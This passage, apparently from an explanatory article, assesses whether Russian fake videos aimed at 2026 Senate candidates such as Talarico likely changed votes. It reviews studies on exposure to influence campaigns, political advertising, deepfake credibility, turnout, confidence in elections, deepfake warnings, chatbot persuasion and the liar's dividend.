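The best-known Russian fake of the campaign therefore did not defeat its target. It may still have lost him votes, but nobody knows how many he would have received without it. There is no comparable election without the videos to measure against, and the vote followed what Cobler describes as a bitter primary battle and the nation's most expensive Senate campaigns.

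A rough calculation shows how easily polls could miss an effect. If 200,000 Texans who planned to vote for Talarico saw one of the videos and 1% of them abandoned him, he would lose 2,000 votes. His lead would shrink by 2,000 if those people stayed home, or by 4,000 if they switched to Ken Paxton, because each switch would also add a vote for Paxton. In an electorate of eight million, 4,000 votes is 0.05%. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, 60 times as much.

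Comparing people who voted before and after the videos appeared would not help much either, because early voting had opened only the day before and first-day voters tend to be more committed than those who wait.

Neither the Ohio result nor the North Carolina result can show whether the fakes of Sherrod Brown and Roy Cooper had a small effect. A large enough margin can rule out a decisive effect, since no plausible fake moves a race by ten points. To find out whether fakes affect voters at all, researchers have to follow the same people over time or run experiments that randomly assign who sees them.

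### Changing minds

The closest study of real exposure to Russian posts, *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (*Nature Communications*, 2023), concerns the 2016 election. Eady, Paskhalis, Zilinsky and colleagues surveyed almost 1,500 American Twitter users in April and October 2016 and identified the accounts each person followed. This let them count the Russian posts that might have appeared in each person's feed and check whether people with more of those posts changed their views more.

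One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent could have seen about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

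This is good evidence against a large effect of that campaign on Twitter. It is weaker evidence about Storm-1516, because the troll factory's staff mostly posted slogans and arguments, while Storm-1516 invents crimes. The study also did not randomly assign exposure or cover Facebook, and its sample of 1,500 was too small to detect a shift of a few votes in a thousand.

Experiments on ordinary political advertising have also found small effects. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) combined 59 experiments in which about 34,000 people watched ads from the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, an ad moved a candidate's favourability by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Vote choice moved by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

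The effect of an advertisement may understate the effect of a fabrication, however, because no campaign would accuse an opponent of sexual assault without evidence. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) presented more than 5,000 Americans with a false scandal about a politician, as a deepfake, audio or text. Nearly half of those who saw the deepfake believed that the scandal had happened, and about the same share believed the other versions.

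If people respond mainly to the accusation, that would help explain why the crude Talarico video spread so widely. But people who believe a scandal won't necessarily change their vote. Many will already dislike the candidate, and others will vote for their party regardless.

### Reinforcing existing beliefs

Linvill makes the more modest claim that operations reinforce beliefs. The concentration of Russian posts among strong Republicans in 2016 is consistent with this.

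Bail, Guay, Maloney and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern a year after that election, in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes and behaviors of American Twitter users in late 2017*. They followed 1,239 Republican and Democratic users for about a month. Those who interacted with Russian accounts were mostly already highly polarised, and the interactions had no substantial effect on any of six measures of attitudes and behaviour.

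These findings are equally consistent with Linvill's account and its opposite. A survey may record no change if a post only hardens a view that someone already holds strongly, just as it would if the post had no effect. A better test would measure what people do after seeing the post, such as whether they share the accusation, donate to the opponent or refuse to believe a correction.

Some experimental evidence supports one part of the process. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, found that people rated false headlines as more accurate if they had seen them once before, even when the headlines were labeled as disputed. The effect was small, but it gives operators a reason to show people the same claim repeatedly, as the accounts replying to politicians did with the Talarico story.

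### Anger, fear and turnout

The anger and fear that Kaplan thinks the final posts aim to provoke may affect turnout differently. In *Election Night's Alright for Fighting*, Valentino and colleagues (2011) used an experiment and national surveys and found that anger raised participation more than anxiety or enthusiasm did. But the experiment measured what people intended to do, and some people who intend to vote don't.

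*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout* (Aggarwal, Allen, Coppock and colleagues, 2023), the largest relevant field experiment, used official turnout records to measure the effect of an $8.9 million programme of social media ads against Trump in 2020. The programme showed the ads to randomly chosen voters in five closely contested states for eight months. It had no detectable effect on overall turnout. Turnout rose by an estimated 0.4 percentage points among likely Biden supporters and fell by an estimated 0.3 points among likely Trump supporters, although the second figure was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

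Russian operators would struggle to match that programme with a few videos in the last two weeks. But the results point in the direction Kaplan's theory predicts, because the ads seem to have affected the two sides differently even though total turnout hardly changed. An analyst who looked only at total turnout in Texas could miss such an effect.

In *When Does Negativity Demobilize?*, Krupnikov (2011) argued that negative messages keep people from voting only if the messages are about the candidate they prefer and reach them after they have chosen that candidate. A late attack on Talarico meets both conditions for his supporters. Earlier in the campaign, those supporters could have switched to another candidate, but by late October their only remaining choice may be between voting for an apparently disgraced candidate and staying home.

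The message also has to reach those supporters. Accounts that had repeatedly shared Storm-1516's attacks on Democrats probably had few Democratic followers, so the Talarico videos were more likely to anger Republicans than to discourage Democrats. Matryoshka's clips of Hollywood actors may have suited Democrats better, but hardly anyone saw them.

### Lowering trust in elections

False claims of fraud have a clearer effect in experiments than false claims about candidates do. *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* (Berlinski, Doyle, Guess and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on a national sample of Americans after the 2018 midterms. People who read unsubstantiated allegations of voter fraud had less confidence in elections than people who did not, especially if they were Republicans or approved of Trump. Adding a fact-check did not measurably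 restore confidence.

It is much harder to say how much of Americans' distrust comes from Russia. Russian messages attacked voting machines, but the president was claiming widespread fraud to a far larger audience. KSL reported that Trump's Justice Department had sued to block certification of Alaska's results if the Senate race there favoured Democrats, and that a federal judge dismissed the case two days before the vote. Compared with news like that, a Russian video about ballots would have added little to distrust.

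Distrust also depends on who is winning. On election day in 2024, Trump baselessly warned of cheating in Philadelphia, but the claims essentially stopped once results came in, according to NPR's *Bomb threats disrupted what was otherwise relatively smooth voting on Election Day* (2024). A fake about the count may therefore have the most effect after a loss, when disappointed voters want an explanation.

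Officials can act in advance to protect confidence in elections. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty, Gehrke and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in the United States and Brazil. Confidence in elections rose when people read beforehand about how officials protect the vote, and also when reassurance came from someone with no partisan reason to give it. The second finding supports the idea that warnings from the Trump administration would have carried unusual weight with Republicans.

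### Whether warnings undo a deepfake

A deepfake can influence people's judgment even when they believe a warning that it is fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with between 175 and 275 participants each, in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or to immoral behaviour. Some first read a warning that the video was fake. Many of these participants still relied on the confession when they later judged the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning.

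A Texan who saw the Talarico video with a correction attached was in a similar situation. But participants in the experiments were judging strangers and had no other information about them. By late October, voters know a good deal about a Senate candidate, and most have a party loyalty that limits the influence of a single clip. Such a clip probably affects a vote less than it affects a judgement about a stranger.

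Given this result, a platform cannot assume that labeling a video cancels the harm of leaving it up. Warnings are still useful because they stop some people from sharing a fake and give journalists and platforms a reason to act.

### Conversations with chatbots

Some of the largest persuasive effects reported for AI come from experiments in which people talk with a chatbot. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,000 Americans talk with one that argued for one of the candidates in the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about ten points.

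Those participants had agreed to a conversation in which the chatbot answered their objections, mostly with facts and arguments about policy. Someone who scrolls past a fake newscast has no such conversation. The figures are a reason to watch for operations that use AI to talk with voters individually, but they don't measure the effect of the Talarico or Parker videos.

### Why small averages may not settle the matter

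An average effect close to zero can still matter in a very close race. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. An operation that attacks nine Senate candidates may need only one race that close to affect an outcome, though its operators can't know beforehand which race it will be. A weakness of this argument is that almost anything, including the weather, could decide a race that close.

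Operators may also benefit from acting late. In the 2006 race for governor of Texas, Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw randomly varied when and where about $2 million of campaign advertising ran. They reported in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) that television ads strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effect quickly faded. The effect of an attack in the last days has less time to wear off before the election. But the story also has less time to spread, and many people have already voted by then.

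Some harm is unrelated to votes and would not show up in any of the studies of attitudes and turnout. Talarico's victory does not undo the damage to the former pupil in Texas or the former intern in Ohio. People who might volunteer for a campaign, or speak publicly about a teacher who later became a politician, now have a reason to hesitate.

Fakes can also make it easier for politicians to dismiss genuine evidence, which researchers call the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested this in *The Liar's Dividend*, with five experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. They presented real political scandals, followed by a response in which the politician called the story misinformation. This response won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen a video of it.

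That last result may not hold for much longer. It depends on people trusting video more than text, and the experiments predate the video generators available in 2026. If voters learn from cases like Talarico's that a stranger's face and voice prove nothing, they will be less likely to believe any witness on video, real or fake.
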